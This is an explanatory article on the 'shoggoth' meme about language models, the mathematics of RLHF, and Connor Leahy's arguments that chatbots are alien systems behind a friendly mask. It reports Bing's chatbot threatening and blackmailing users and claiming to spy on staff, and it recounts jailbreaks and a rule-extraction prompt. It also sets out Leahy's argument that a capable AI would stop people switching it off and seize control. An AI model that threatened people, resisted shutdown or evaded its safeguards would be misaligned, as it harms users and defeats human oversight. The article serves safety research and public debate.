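# Connor Leahy on language models as alien minds, and the shoggoth metaphor

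## What is the shoggoth meme, and how did it reach the press?

The "shoggoth with a smiley face" is an internet meme about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The meme shows a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction holding up a small smiling mask. The monster represents a model trained only to predict text, and the mask represents the friendly manner that later training adds. A Twitter user drew the first version a month after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By the summer of 2023, the New York Times, CNBC and The Economist had all written about it.

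Connor Leahy described much the same picture to Time in February 2023, saying that developers were putting a smiling mask on alien systems. He was then running Conjecture, an AI safety company. He had founded it after EleutherAI, a volunteer community that built the first open-source large language models, according to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*. Since 2026 he has been US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs members of Congress on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI and wants a global ban on developing it.

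The joke in the drawing is a technical one, and it depends on how companies turn a text predictor into a chatbot.

### From text prediction to chatbot

Developers begin with a base model, which is trained only to predict text and continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, an international convention on plant varieties and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, responds to the same prompt with two sentences that identify Bush as president and give his terms of office.

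Everything that happens between those two kinds of output is called post-training. OpenAI published the classic recipe in March 2022 for InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 hired contractors write example answers to prompts, then trained the base model GPT-3 further on answers to about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The model still predicts the next piece of text, but the text now consists of questions followed by good answers, so the model picks up the format of an assistant.

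Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to score any answer. The difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other, so a gap of 1 means a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

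In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the chatbot writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called PPO then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human needs to read the answers at this stage, because the reward model's scores replace the contractors' judgments.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, it did so in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model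 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

### What RLHF optimises

If a high score were the only goal, training could push the chatbot toward odd text that happens to please the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with. In its standard form, the quantity to maximise for a prompt $x$ is

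$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is a reply, $r$ is its score, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, which for InstructGPT meant GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average score of the replies. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the replies have moved: for each reply, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the replies the new model gives. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the price of change. (The finished InstructGPT had a third term as well, which rewarded it for still predicting ordinary text, because RLHF alone had lowered its results on some standard language tests.)

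This problem has an exact solution, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives. Take each reply's starting probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation, and the starting model has two possible replies, one warm and one blunt, each with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for the warm reply and 0 for the blunt one, and β is 0.5. The warm reply's weight becomes 0.5 × e², or about 3.69, while the blunt reply's stays at 0.5. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.88 for the warm reply and 0.12 for the blunt one.

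It may seem strange that the best solution keeps a reply that scores nothing. The penalty is the reason, as a comparison with two other policies makes plain:

| Probability of the warm reply | Average score | Penalty (β × divergence) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no change) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 (ideal solution) | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 (blunt reply eliminated) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

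Removing the last of the bluntness adds more to the divergence penalty than to the score. A smaller β reduces that penalty, so at β = 0.1 the blunt reply would turn up about once in 22,000 times. At β = 5 it would still have a probability of 0.45. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model with a very large β stays close to where it started, and as β approaches zero it concentrates on the highest-scoring replies among those the starting model could already give.

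The prompt matters as much as β does. Suppose a prompt makes the starting model give the blunt reply 99% of the time, with the same rewards and β = 0.5 as before. The same calculation now gives the blunt reply a probability of 0.93. Training has favoured the warm reply exactly as strongly as in the first case, but the effect hardly shows. In this simple setting, this is how a jailbreak works: a prompt gets a model to behave in ways its training was meant to prevent.

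The technical idea behind "only a mask" is that RLHF changes the odds of replies the model could already give, so the disfavoured ones become rarer but remain possible.

The formula is an idealisation, though, because it treats the probability of every reply as something trainers can set separately. Real training adjusts parameters that all replies share, and PPO only approximates the ideal solution. The formula also describes only how often each reply comes out. Two networks could give the same replies at the same rates and work quite differently inside, so the formula cannot show whether anything monstrous, or anything in particular, lies behind the polite answers.

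Post-training has also grown, which is a further reason for caution. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of it, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer method that rewards a model for answers a program can check, such as the result of a mathematics problem. He rejects the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the view in the paper *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* that a model learns nearly all it knows in pretraining and the rest is a matter of format. He points out that base models given reinforcement learning on mathematics problems begin writing long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests. Post-training used only about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, but Lambert expects the share to keep rising. His evidence is strong on skills but bears less directly on friendliness, which the mask in the meme stands for and which still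 comes largely from training on preferences.

### The drawing and its versions

Lovecraft wrote *At the Mountains of Madness* in 1931, and the magazine Astounding Stories published it in 1936. In the story, explorers find a ruined city in Antarctica that belonged to the Elder Things, an extraterrestrial race who had bred the shoggoths as servants. A shoggoth is a mass of protoplasm that forms eyes and limbs as its work requires. Some shoggoths eventually developed minds of their own and rebelled.

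People had linked the shoggoth to AI before anyone drew the meme. Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a 2024 study based on 1,271 Twitter posts, trace the link to 2015 and DeepDream, a Google program that turned photographs into images crowded with eyes and animal parts. A Reddit user who saw one of these pictures asked whether the program had created a shoggoth. For the next seven years the comparison was about how such pictures looked, until the meme applied it to the model itself.

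On 30 December 2022, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted a crude black-and-white drawing of two identical tentacled creatures covered in eyes. It was a reply to another user, @lovetheusers, who had written that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and so had modified it to be understandable. One creature was labelled "GPT-3", and the other, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", had a little smiley face on the end of a tentacle. Goujon and Ricci date the post to 31 December, a difference that time zones would explain. They also note that the labels are slightly wrong, since the model underneath ChatGPT was GPT-3.5. The drawing collected only about 600 likes in its first two months, according to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture.

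In mid-January 2023 @repligate, who writes under the name Janus, added a speech bubble in which the masked creature says it merely exhibits behaviours "engineered into my programming by my creators", a fair parody of how ChatGPT then talked about itself. Janus's essay *Simulators*, published the previous September, had argued that a base model is best thought of as a simulator that can produce many characters, none of which is the model's own identity. When the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote about the essay on 26 January, he used the two shoggoths to explain it, and @TetraspaceWest posted a coloured version to mark the occasion. Alexander described RLHF in milder terms than the picture suggests. He wrote that a simulator punished for simulating bad characters ends up simulating a single good one, the helpful assistant. Researchers now tend to call such a character a persona.

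The version most people know came from @anthrupad on 5 February. It is far more elaborate, and its labels match the stages of training. The huge body with its gaping mouth is "unsupervised learning", meaning text prediction. A pinkish human face growing out of it is supervised fine-tuning. The yellow smiley is RLHF, with the words "cherry on top", a reference to AI researcher Yann LeCun's old comparison of reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. The drawing makes its argument through the relative sizes of these parts, which roughly matched each stage's share of the training data in 2022. In early March Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used the drawing to explain the three stages in a series of posts that got nearly 700,000 views.

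By then the joke had reached a mass audience. On 22 February Elon Musk posted a computer-generated picture of a greenish creature, with a caption in the standard chatbot style about being "helpful, informative, and objective". The post had 72,000 likes before he deleted it.

### Into the newspapers

Goujon and Ricci list a Financial Times essay of 12 April 2023 by the investor Ian Hogarth among the first articles to bring the shoggoth into the wider debate about AI. Kevin Roose explained the meme to general readers in the New York Times on 30 May, under a headline about an "octopus-like creature" that had become an emblem of AI. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Roose the previous winter that it wanted to be free and alive, a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth", according to Farrell and Shalizi's *Behold the AI shoggoth*.

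When Roose asked what the drawing meant, the meme's creator said the shoggoth stands for "something that thinks in a way that humans don't understand", a way totally unlike human thinking. The answer appears in extracts that O'Toole (2024) posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list in *Meme in AI*. The creator added that the comparison did not have to imply that a language model is evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable.

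Others have read more into the picture than that. Know Your Meme says it shows companies masking the "true powers" of their chatbots to make them fit for public consumption. O'Toole sees the creature as indifferent to human needs and the mask as letting it pretend to care. A monster with a smiley face naturally suggests both hidden power and false concern, and Lovecraft's story of servants who turn on their makers encourages these readings. But @TetraspaceWest made neither claim to Roose, and neither follows from the mathematics of RLHF, which allows for replies that training has made rare but doesn't describe motives.

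More coverage followed within weeks. On 12 June CNBC published an article by Mike Calia in which S. T. Joshi, the leading scholar of Lovecraft, gave his view of the meme. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi wrote about it in The Economist on 21 June, and the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling did so in Newsweek a week later. Goujon and Ricci found that posts about shoggoths and AI had risen sharply in February and were already declining when Roose's article briefly revived them.

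Researchers still use the image. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture for students of post-training, Lambert calls the meme "stronger than ever" and includes a photograph of shoggoth stickers from a party at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2025. He thinks the meme is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models, which is closer to how its creator explained it to Roose.

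## What did Leahy say about alien minds, and what did he conclude?

Leahy's remark about the smiling mask appeared in Billy Perrigo's TIME article of 17 February 2023, *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. Earlier that month, Microsoft had given a select group of users access to a Bing chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, got the chatbot to reveal what looked like its list of rules and its internal codename, Sydney, and posted a screenshot on Twitter.

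Five days later he asked Bing what it knew about him. The reply gave his public details correctly, called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", and said that Bing did not want to harm him or be harmed by him, ending with a smiley-face emoji. Bing also told a journalist at The Verge, without evidence, that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams, and it threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar with blackmail before deleting the messages. Microsoft admitted that the chatbot tended to stray from its intended behavior, especially in conversations of 15 or more questions.

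Perrigo quoted Leahy at length on all this. Leahy's comments contain several claims, and some of them need much more evidence than others.

Leahy said of language models, "These things are alien," and he thought that good and evil "don't really make sense" as descriptions of an alien. He was not accusing Bing of malice. He called them alien because of how they are made, and he thought nobody should expect a "huge pile of math" trained on the whole internet to be normal or understandable. He didn't mind whether people called such a system intelligent, since it could plainly solve problems, persuade people and threaten them.

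He also said that none of this was "coded behavior", which is the easiest of his claims to defend. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, and the behaviour results from training, though people imagine that someone chose what to put into the program. Nobody at Microsoft intended the Sydney episode, and nobody at OpenAI intended ChatGPT to respond as it did to DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a popular jailbreak that got it to break the company's rules on violent and sexual content.

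Leahy argued that reinforcement learning leaves the system beneath the mask as alien as before. He granted that it works up to a point: "If you don't push it too far, the smiley face stays on." An unexpected prompt, he said, then exposes a "massive underbelly of insanity, of weird thought processes and clearly non-human understanding". The mathematics of RLHF explains the sudden change, but insanity and non-human understanding are claims about the system's inner workings.

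Leahy added that AI systems do not become less alien as they become more powerful, but he didn't compare weaker and stronger models to show this, and one bad month for one chatbot can't establish a trend. His conclusion from the episode was fairly measured. He called Sydney "a warning shot" and said he expected this type of system to become existentially dangerous, though Bing was not yet that dangerous.

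All this closely resembles the meme, but the word "shoggoth" appears in none of Leahy's TIME quotations, and he did not use it when he came back to smiley faces on a podcast later that year. At least one account of his career treats the shoggoth as an extension of his metaphor, but the drawing is seven weeks older than the article, and the labelled version came out 12 days before it. He may well have seen one of them, but without a statement from him, the only link is the resemblance. In the summer of 2026, he told Joel Beasley on Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence* that he loved Lovecraft as a child, but he brought up the stories to talk about forbidden knowledge and ideas that drive people mad.

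### The argument behind the picture

Leahy gave his reasons more fully in June 2023, when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Put in order, they run as follows:

1. Developers do not write a neural network's behaviour. They grow it through training.
2. Nobody can say why a network gave a particular answer, or how it will behave in situations nobody has tried.
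3. A system can understand what people want, and behave well in most conversations, without caring about what they want.
4. A capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and to stop people from interfering.
5. Companies are making these systems more capable and connecting them to everything they can.

Leahy concluded that, if nothing changes, someone will build a system that takes control from humans, and that people will probably not survive it.

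When Greenberg questioned Leahy's claim that "we have no idea how these systems work", Leahy conceded that it was "a bit of an exaggeration". He offered "basically no idea" instead, and admitted that it was not much of an improvement. He could not say why GPT had given a certain answer, nor could he go into the model, find the thoughts that led to the answer and repair them. He would find only billions of numbers, and what they mean is an unsolved scientific problem. But he thought it was solvable, and guessed that the greatest physicists would work it out in ten years or so if they gave up string theory for neural networks. That makes language models a neglected problem rather than something humans can never understand, which is a weaker claim than the one @TetraspaceWest made to Roose about a nature that might be unknowable.

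The step about caring came up when Greenberg asked whether a really intelligent AI would know that a request for coffee is not permission to kill anyone. Leahy agreed that it might. ChatGPT could already explain its creators' intentions quite well and usually acted on them, but it stopped doing so when given a jailbreak prompt. In this argument, an AI cares if it keeps behaving well when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything.

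His fullest explanation of why RLHF can't provide this comes from another 2023 podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*. He compared the method to "clicker training an alien", after the small noisemaker that dog trainers use to mark good behaviour. If a model threatens a user and the trainer gives it a thumbs down, it might learn not to threaten users, but it might also learn not to get caught threatening them, to use fewer full stops or to avoid the word "green". Leahy expected it to learn a mixture of many such lessons. He said the right one might carry over to new situations, but that no theory gives a reason to expect it.

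Leahy didn't object to RLHF as a way to make a product nicer, but he did object to calling it progress on alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI system to do reliably what people want. When the interviewer suggested that Sydney was less aligned than ChatGPT, he answered "Not in the ways I care about". In his view, a lab that only paints "incrementally larger smiley faces" is like someone who protects a password file by moving it two folders deeper. He would be persuaded by a model that nobody on the entire internet could prompt into saying something OpenAI didn't want it to say.

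That is an extreme standard, and he defended it with what security engineers call the security mindset, which means assuming that a system is unsafe until someone proves otherwise. A wall with one small hole may be good enough against random knocks, but not against an intelligent opponent looking for holes. The comparison is fair if future AI systems will be opponents of that kind. Jailbreaks aren't evidence that they will be, because in a jailbreak a person looks for the hole.

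The argument therefore depends heavily on the step about goals, which Leahy explained with a robot sent to fetch coffee. If its owner reaches for the off switch, the robot stops them because it has worked out that it can't fetch coffee once it is off, not because it has a will to live. A dangerous AI doesn't need to hate anyone either, just as people who flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants that live there.

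Greenberg objected that people who want money aren't usually willing to end all life on earth to get it. Leahy answered that most people put limited effort into a goal and then settle for what they have. He said developers optimise AI systems for optimising, so he expected the systems to be more like speedrunners, who put enormous effort into finishing a video game slightly faster. This is the weakest part of the argument, because although training pushes a network's parameters toward a higher score, it doesn't follow that the finished network will push any goal of its own to the limit.

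Leahy's claims about what companies and hobbyists would do were better founded. He had tried AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could set itself tasks, search the web and save notes. Its example goal was to make as much money as possible. He thought the program was too primitive to be dangerous, but he expected systems of that type to end the world. He said that within a couple of years they would either kill everyone or be held in check by governments or a safer design. More than three years later, the catastrophe has not happened, though AI agents are now ordinary products.

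Leahy's descriptions of these minds are also in tension with each other. In an interview recorded in December 2022 for MLST, a machine learning podcast, he urged people to "dehumanise" their thinking to avoid anthropomorphic bias, according to the episode summary. His refusal to call Bing good or evil fits that advice. Yet he asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand copies of an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, without emotions or mercy, and called it "a complete sociopath". That term describes a kind of human being and carries the moral judgement he had ruled out. He also spoke on the Future of Life Institute podcast of "fundamentally alien goals", after telling TIME that "we don't know what they want", which would mean we don't know whether their goals are alien. His argument is stronger if it rests only on that ignorance and concludes that developers should prove a powerful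 system is safe before they build it.

### Cognitive emulation

Eight days after the TIME article, Leahy's company, Conjecture, proposed a different way to build AI. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) aimed for "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences). Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because its competitors were racing to build the most powerful AI they could, so Leahy's interviews explain the idea better than the proposal does.

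A cognitive emulation system, or CoEm, would solve problems the way humans do. It would be software with many parts, only some of them neural networks. Leahy told Greenberg to imagine a user who can't code asking GPT-4 for a program. The user can't tell whether the result does what they asked or hides something malicious. Asking GPT-4 to explain the code doesn't help much. It will give a plausible explanation, but if the user deletes that and asks again, it may give a completely different one, because nothing ties the explanation to the process that produced the code.

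A CoEm would produce the program along with a "causal reasoning trace", a record of the thoughts, evidence and decisions that actually led to it. The user could ask why the system took any given step and follow the answer back to the underlying facts.

Leahy thought this was possible because an unbroken chain of human reasoning explained every part of the computer in front of him. He did not know how all of it worked, but with enough time he could check the reasoning by reading the source code, studying transistor physics and questioning the engineers. Thousands of people had to understand one another to build the machine, so no step could depend on something that nobody could explain. A species whose children inherited all their parents' memories might do science through leaps that no human could follow. He expected neural networks to learn such "crazy, complex, alien leaps of logic" unless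 people built them not to. Humans do science without these leaps, so they aren't needed to reach a human level.

Here "alien" has a more precise meaning than in TIME. It describes reasoning that can't be broken down into steps a person can check, regardless of how polite the system seems or what its goals are.

Greenberg pointed out that human scientists make intuitive leaps too. They follow hunches they can't explain and only afterwards produce evidence that lets others check the result. Leahy largely agreed. He thought that reproducing human intuition cleanly would take a 50-year research project, and that large language models could substitute for it in the meantime. This concession leaves unreadable networks inside the system that was supposed to replace them. The design can still limit the damage if each network does only a small job and people can inspect the steps between them. Conjecture's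 later web page, *Cognitive Emulation*, similarly recommended that developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks and build AI from components, "using LLMs sparingly".

Leahy said that even a perfect CoEm would not solve alignment, the problem he cared about most. "This does not give you alignment," he told Greenberg. "What this gives you is a bounded system." He explained that an aligned system asked to shoot you in the foot would refuse and bring you flowers, but a CoEm "takes off the whole leg". It would have no personality or goals of its own, and it could invent nothing that von Neumann could not have invented. But someone who put it in a loop like AutoGPT's and told it to build nanotechnology would break the bounds and, he thought, die. He wanted nation-state-level security around any such system, and he wanted researchers to use it to work on alignment.

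He said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that he did not expect it to be ready in time. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was closing. He explained why in Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, a German interview he recorded after joining ControlAI. He said the company had done some good work, but billions were going to the large AI developers and almost nothing to safety research.

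### From alien minds to a ban

By then he had changed how he explained the danger. In 2024 he and four co-authors published The Compendium, a long document on the race to build AGI and the risk of extinction. He discussed it on the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), an episode with a chapter titled "AI is grown, not written". He had told Greenberg much the same in 2023, but as one step in a longer argument. In 2026 he used nearly the same words to explain to Beasley what most people misunderstand about AI, and he did not mention an alien or a mask.

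On The Great Simplification (2025), he also made a simpler comparison, asking who would win if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources. Listeners can follow this without a theory of what goes on inside a language model, but they have to accept its assumption that the AI will want the resources.

Leahy's view of the models' inner workings has barely changed. He told Everlast AI that researchers know almost nothing about how an AI thinks, perhaps about as much as neuroscientists know about a person's thoughts. That comparison weakens the case for calling the systems alien, because nobody can read a human mind from a brain scan either, and people don't consider other humans alien for that reason.

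He is still wary of taking a model's friendly manner at face value. In the same interview he described a friend, a leading safety researcher, who had come to believe that Anthropic's Claude has true goodness in it and could be trusted with control of the world. Leahy presented this as a case of "AI psychosis". The interviewer also asked about GPT-4o, which thousands of attached users had campaigned to keep when OpenAI moved to retire it. Asked whether the model had arranged the campaign to save itself, Leahy said he thought it was mostly chance, but added that evolution also works by chance and still produces behaviour that looks like strategy.

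Leahy's proposed remedy has changed the most. When he spoke to Greenberg in 2023, he already wanted governments to step in, but he was also running a company with a technical plan. At ControlAI he works for a ban on superintelligence, by which he means fully autonomous systems vastly more competent than humans at almost everything. He now cites jailbreaks to support the ban. He told Beasley that the White House had recently taken Anthropic's Fable model offline because of a jailbreak, and that a group of technologists had protested that every model has jailbreaks and nobody knows how to remove them. Leahy took this as a reason to worry more. In 2023 he had treated a jailbreak as a glimpse of non-human thought, but with Beasley he needed it only to prove that developers can't control what they sell, which would be true even if the models weren't alien minds.

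Beasley asked where ordinary AI ends and superintelligence begins. Leahy said nobody knows, and compared the situation to driving in thick fog toward a cliff. For legislation, he favours the definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which he summarised as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the United States government. He accepted that this is very broad, and would narrow it as scientists learn more. He is open to superintelligence if they ever find out how to control it, which he thinks might take three generations.

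## What do critics say is wrong with the metaphor?

The best-known critics of the metaphor were responding to the drawing or to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risk of extinction from AI, rather than to Leahy. The experts who played down the Sydney episode in the press were talking about Bing. Leahy's interviewers, above all Spencer Greenberg, raised objections with him in person, but they mostly asked about his argument about extinction and his plan to prevent it. Some of the criticisms below therefore apply more to the meme than to anything Leahy said.

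### Is there one creature under the mask?

The drawing shows a single animal behind the smiley face. In early 2023 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected to this in *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*. The user compared people who look for a model's real identity to victims of a shell game, who keep guessing which shell hides the ball after the swindler has removed it. The user suggested that the model might be "a giant pile of masks", some good and some bad, and none of them its true identity. The model could play a shoggoth if someone asked, but the shoggoth would also be a mask.

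A pile of masks could still be extremely capable. One of the masks might be a genius, or the model might use the best mask for each job. It might also combine them. Suppose a question appears in a text that a scientist, a doctor or a poet is equally likely to have written. The scientist is evenly split between answers A and B, the doctor between A and C, and the poet between A and D. Averaging them gives A a probability of one half and B, C and D one sixth each, so the model favors A although no single character was sure of it.

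This picture builds on Janus's idea of the base model as a simulator of characters. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) states it most carefully. Two of the three gave their affiliation as EleutherAI, so this alternative to the shoggoth came partly from the community Leahy had founded.

In their account, a chatbot starts with a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model continues this text as someone who fits the description would. As the conversation continues, the user's words add to or override that description, and the character changes. The model resembles an improviser more than an actor with a script, because it never commits to one role.

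The game of twenty questions illustrates this. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones, so if it has said that the object is a fruit and grows on trees, the object could still be an apple or a pear. When asked to reveal the object, it may name the apple, but if the user regenerates the reply, it may name the pear. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way, with many remaining possible at once and each exchange ruling some out.

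They conclude that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, and that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". Yet they also write of the "fundamentally inhuman nature" of these systems. Their argument counts against the drawing's hidden creature, but it is compatible with much of what Leahy told TIME, because the underbelly of weird thought processes he described need not belong to a single being. Their paper dealt mainly with base models, so it is a less certain guide to today's chatbots, which go through far more post-training.

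The best reply to the LessWrong post was in its comments. One commenter argued that a mask can't compute anything, so something has to choose the characters and produce their words, and called that process the shoggoth. The commenter added that the shoggoth doesn't speak English, and that anyone who wants to observe it should ignore the conversation and look at the pieces of text that go in and the probabilities that come out. Others were happy to call a pile of masks a shoggoth, and one had always assumed that the many masks were why it had so many eyes. The post's author could accept such a definition, but worried that most people who hear "shoggoth" imagine one coherent mind with a plan.

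The same commenter also considered whether the process wants anything, imagining an agent whose only aim is to make little balls obey the laws of physics. Someone could arrange the balls to simulate a creature that wants to take over the world of balls, or one that wants a pint of chocolate ice cream, but neither desire would belong to the agent moving the balls. The author's counterexample was a model that becomes a benevolent ruler if the first word of its prompt has an even number of letters, and destroys the world if the number is odd. Nothing useful can be said about what that model wants until someone writes the prompt.

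Another commenter argued that the process must be at least as clever as the cleverest character it can play, and that in a sufficiently general system its habits would become goals. The author answered that physics produces human beings without being intelligent. The commenter replied that physics operates particle by particle, while a predictor with limited computing power has to take shortcuts, and good shortcuts require reasoning. This is a good argument that something sophisticated happens inside a language model, but a weaker argument that the model has goals, because skill at predicting text does not imply a goal of changing the world to make text easier to predict.

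### Does human writing make a human-like mind?

Yudkowsky has argued that humans occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, so an AI could easily land somewhere far away and dangerous. Quintin Pope disputed this in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He expected AI systems to occupy a small corner too, much as real data usually fills only a small part of the space of possible data. He also thought that machine learning uses processes quite similar to human ones, and that training on human writing makes the systems even more similar to humans.

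Leahy knew the objection. A chapter of the Future of Life Institute's interview *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023) is titled "Human data = human AI?", and his thinking on the objection appears in two other interviews from that year.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), recorded a few weeks before the Sydney episode, Leahy accepted much of the premise. He said that a human brain differs from a chimpanzee's mainly in size, as GPT-4 differs from GPT-3, and that the other difference is memes, meaning ideas that people pass on to one another. By his account, anatomically modern humans made simple stone tools for some 70,000 years, then suddenly developed art and better technology with no visible change in their skeletons. When the interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that AI could import humanity's memes from its training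 data and catch up quickly, Leahy said "Exactly".

He took this as a reason to expect rapid progress, not as reassurance. But if culture is most of what separates people from chimpanzees, a system that absorbs that culture should have something recognisably human in it.

Leahy's remarks to Greenberg on Clearer Thinking suggest a possible answer. He said that people evolved laziness because their ancestors were short of energy, and that developers have no reason to give an AI such limits. On this view, writing passes on what humans know without the drives that hold them back. He also specified that a CoEm would not be a big neural network trained on human data, so he evidently didn't think such data was enough to produce human reasoning. The weak point is that a model trained to predict human text must also predict lazy, frightened and merciful people. Leahy's evolutionary argument doesn't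 show whether the model ends up with anything like their drives, because that depends on its inner workings.

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* replies to Pope more directly. It asks readers to imagine a language model that can translate between a human language and an alien one. The linguist Daniel Everett has demonstrated how a person can begin to learn a language he has never heard by communicating with a speaker who shares no language with him. A language model learns to translate by predicting one piece of text after another. Both may end up translating well, but that does not show that they reached this result in the same way.

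The physicist Sean Carroll put the same problem to a guest three years later, in Preposterous Universe's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). He said that even if a model's answers were indistinguishable from a person's, it might have rediscovered how humans think or found a different way to the same answers, "a kind of alien intelligence". Carroll also mentioned a famous case where the answers did differ, when models miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so the mistake may have more to do with the form of their input than with how they reason.

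Neither side has an easy argument. In March 2024 a LessWrong user asked in *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?* where to find a case that models are alien inside despite their human training text. The user had rightly ruled out the argument that the space of possible minds is very large, since it concerns minds in general and the dispute is about minds made from human writing. Pope's argument also has a limit. Human writing includes threats, fraud and cruelty, so a model could be thoroughly human-like and still be untrustworthy.

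### Are markets and bureaucracies shoggoths too?

Farrell and Shalizi accept that language models are vast and inhuman but deny that this is new. Farrell (2023) explains in *Shoggoths amongst us* that the argument goes back to an essay Shalizi wrote in 2012. In Shalizi's view, people who expected a Singularity, the point at which artificial intelligence surpasses humans and perhaps replaces them, were two centuries late. He argued that the industrial revolution had already produced the market and the bureaucracy, which are huge information-processing systems with no human-like purpose and a relentless drive to expand.

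Before that, people mostly traded with neighbours and owed loyalty to someone they knew. Such relationships suit human brains, but they can't organise a large society. Markets and bureaucracies can, because they condense what millions of people know into prices, rules and categories. Language models condense what people have written, which is more than any individual could take in. On this account, everything behind the mask is the work of human beings, though it looks unfamiliar.

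The comparison with markets and bureaucracies changes what there is to fear. Societies have lived with both for generations, often badly, and have learned to restrain them to some extent. The comparison also weakens the idea that an alien system must be a rebellious servant. But it is limited because markets and bureaucracies run on people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. Replacing those people with AI systems would remove that check.

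Leahy half agrees with the comparison. He told Greenberg that a massive amount of human thinking takes place outside the brain, in tools, institutions and social networks, but he drew the opposite lesson. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once and have to communicate through imprecise words, so whatever they use to coordinate must be simple enough for them to follow, a restriction that neural networks don't have.

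That distinguishes a language model from a tax office, but it less clearly distinguishes one from a market. Farrell cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a complex economy depends on a huge amount of unwritten, informal knowledge. A buyer can see a price but can't trace the thousands of judgements behind it. If a system is alien because it is impossible to trace, then markets are alien too, and people have depended on them for a long time.

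### Is a chatbot only imitating people?

On the day TIME published Leahy's comments about Bing, AFP's *Angry Bing chatbot just mimicking humans, say experts* (2023) reported a less dramatic explanation from other experts. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University thought the chatbot was mimicking online conversations, so an exchange that turned angry would probably stay angry, as online arguments do. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that Bing's mixture of threats and declarations of love came from conflicting demands to stay positive and to imitate what it had learned from people. The analyst Yoram Wurmser said the result was lifelike, "but it's still statistical outputs".

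Leahy would not have disputed the last point, since he himself called the system a huge pile of math. Neubig's explanation is more useful because it covers why long conversations were the ones that went wrong, which Leahy's account does not explain. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

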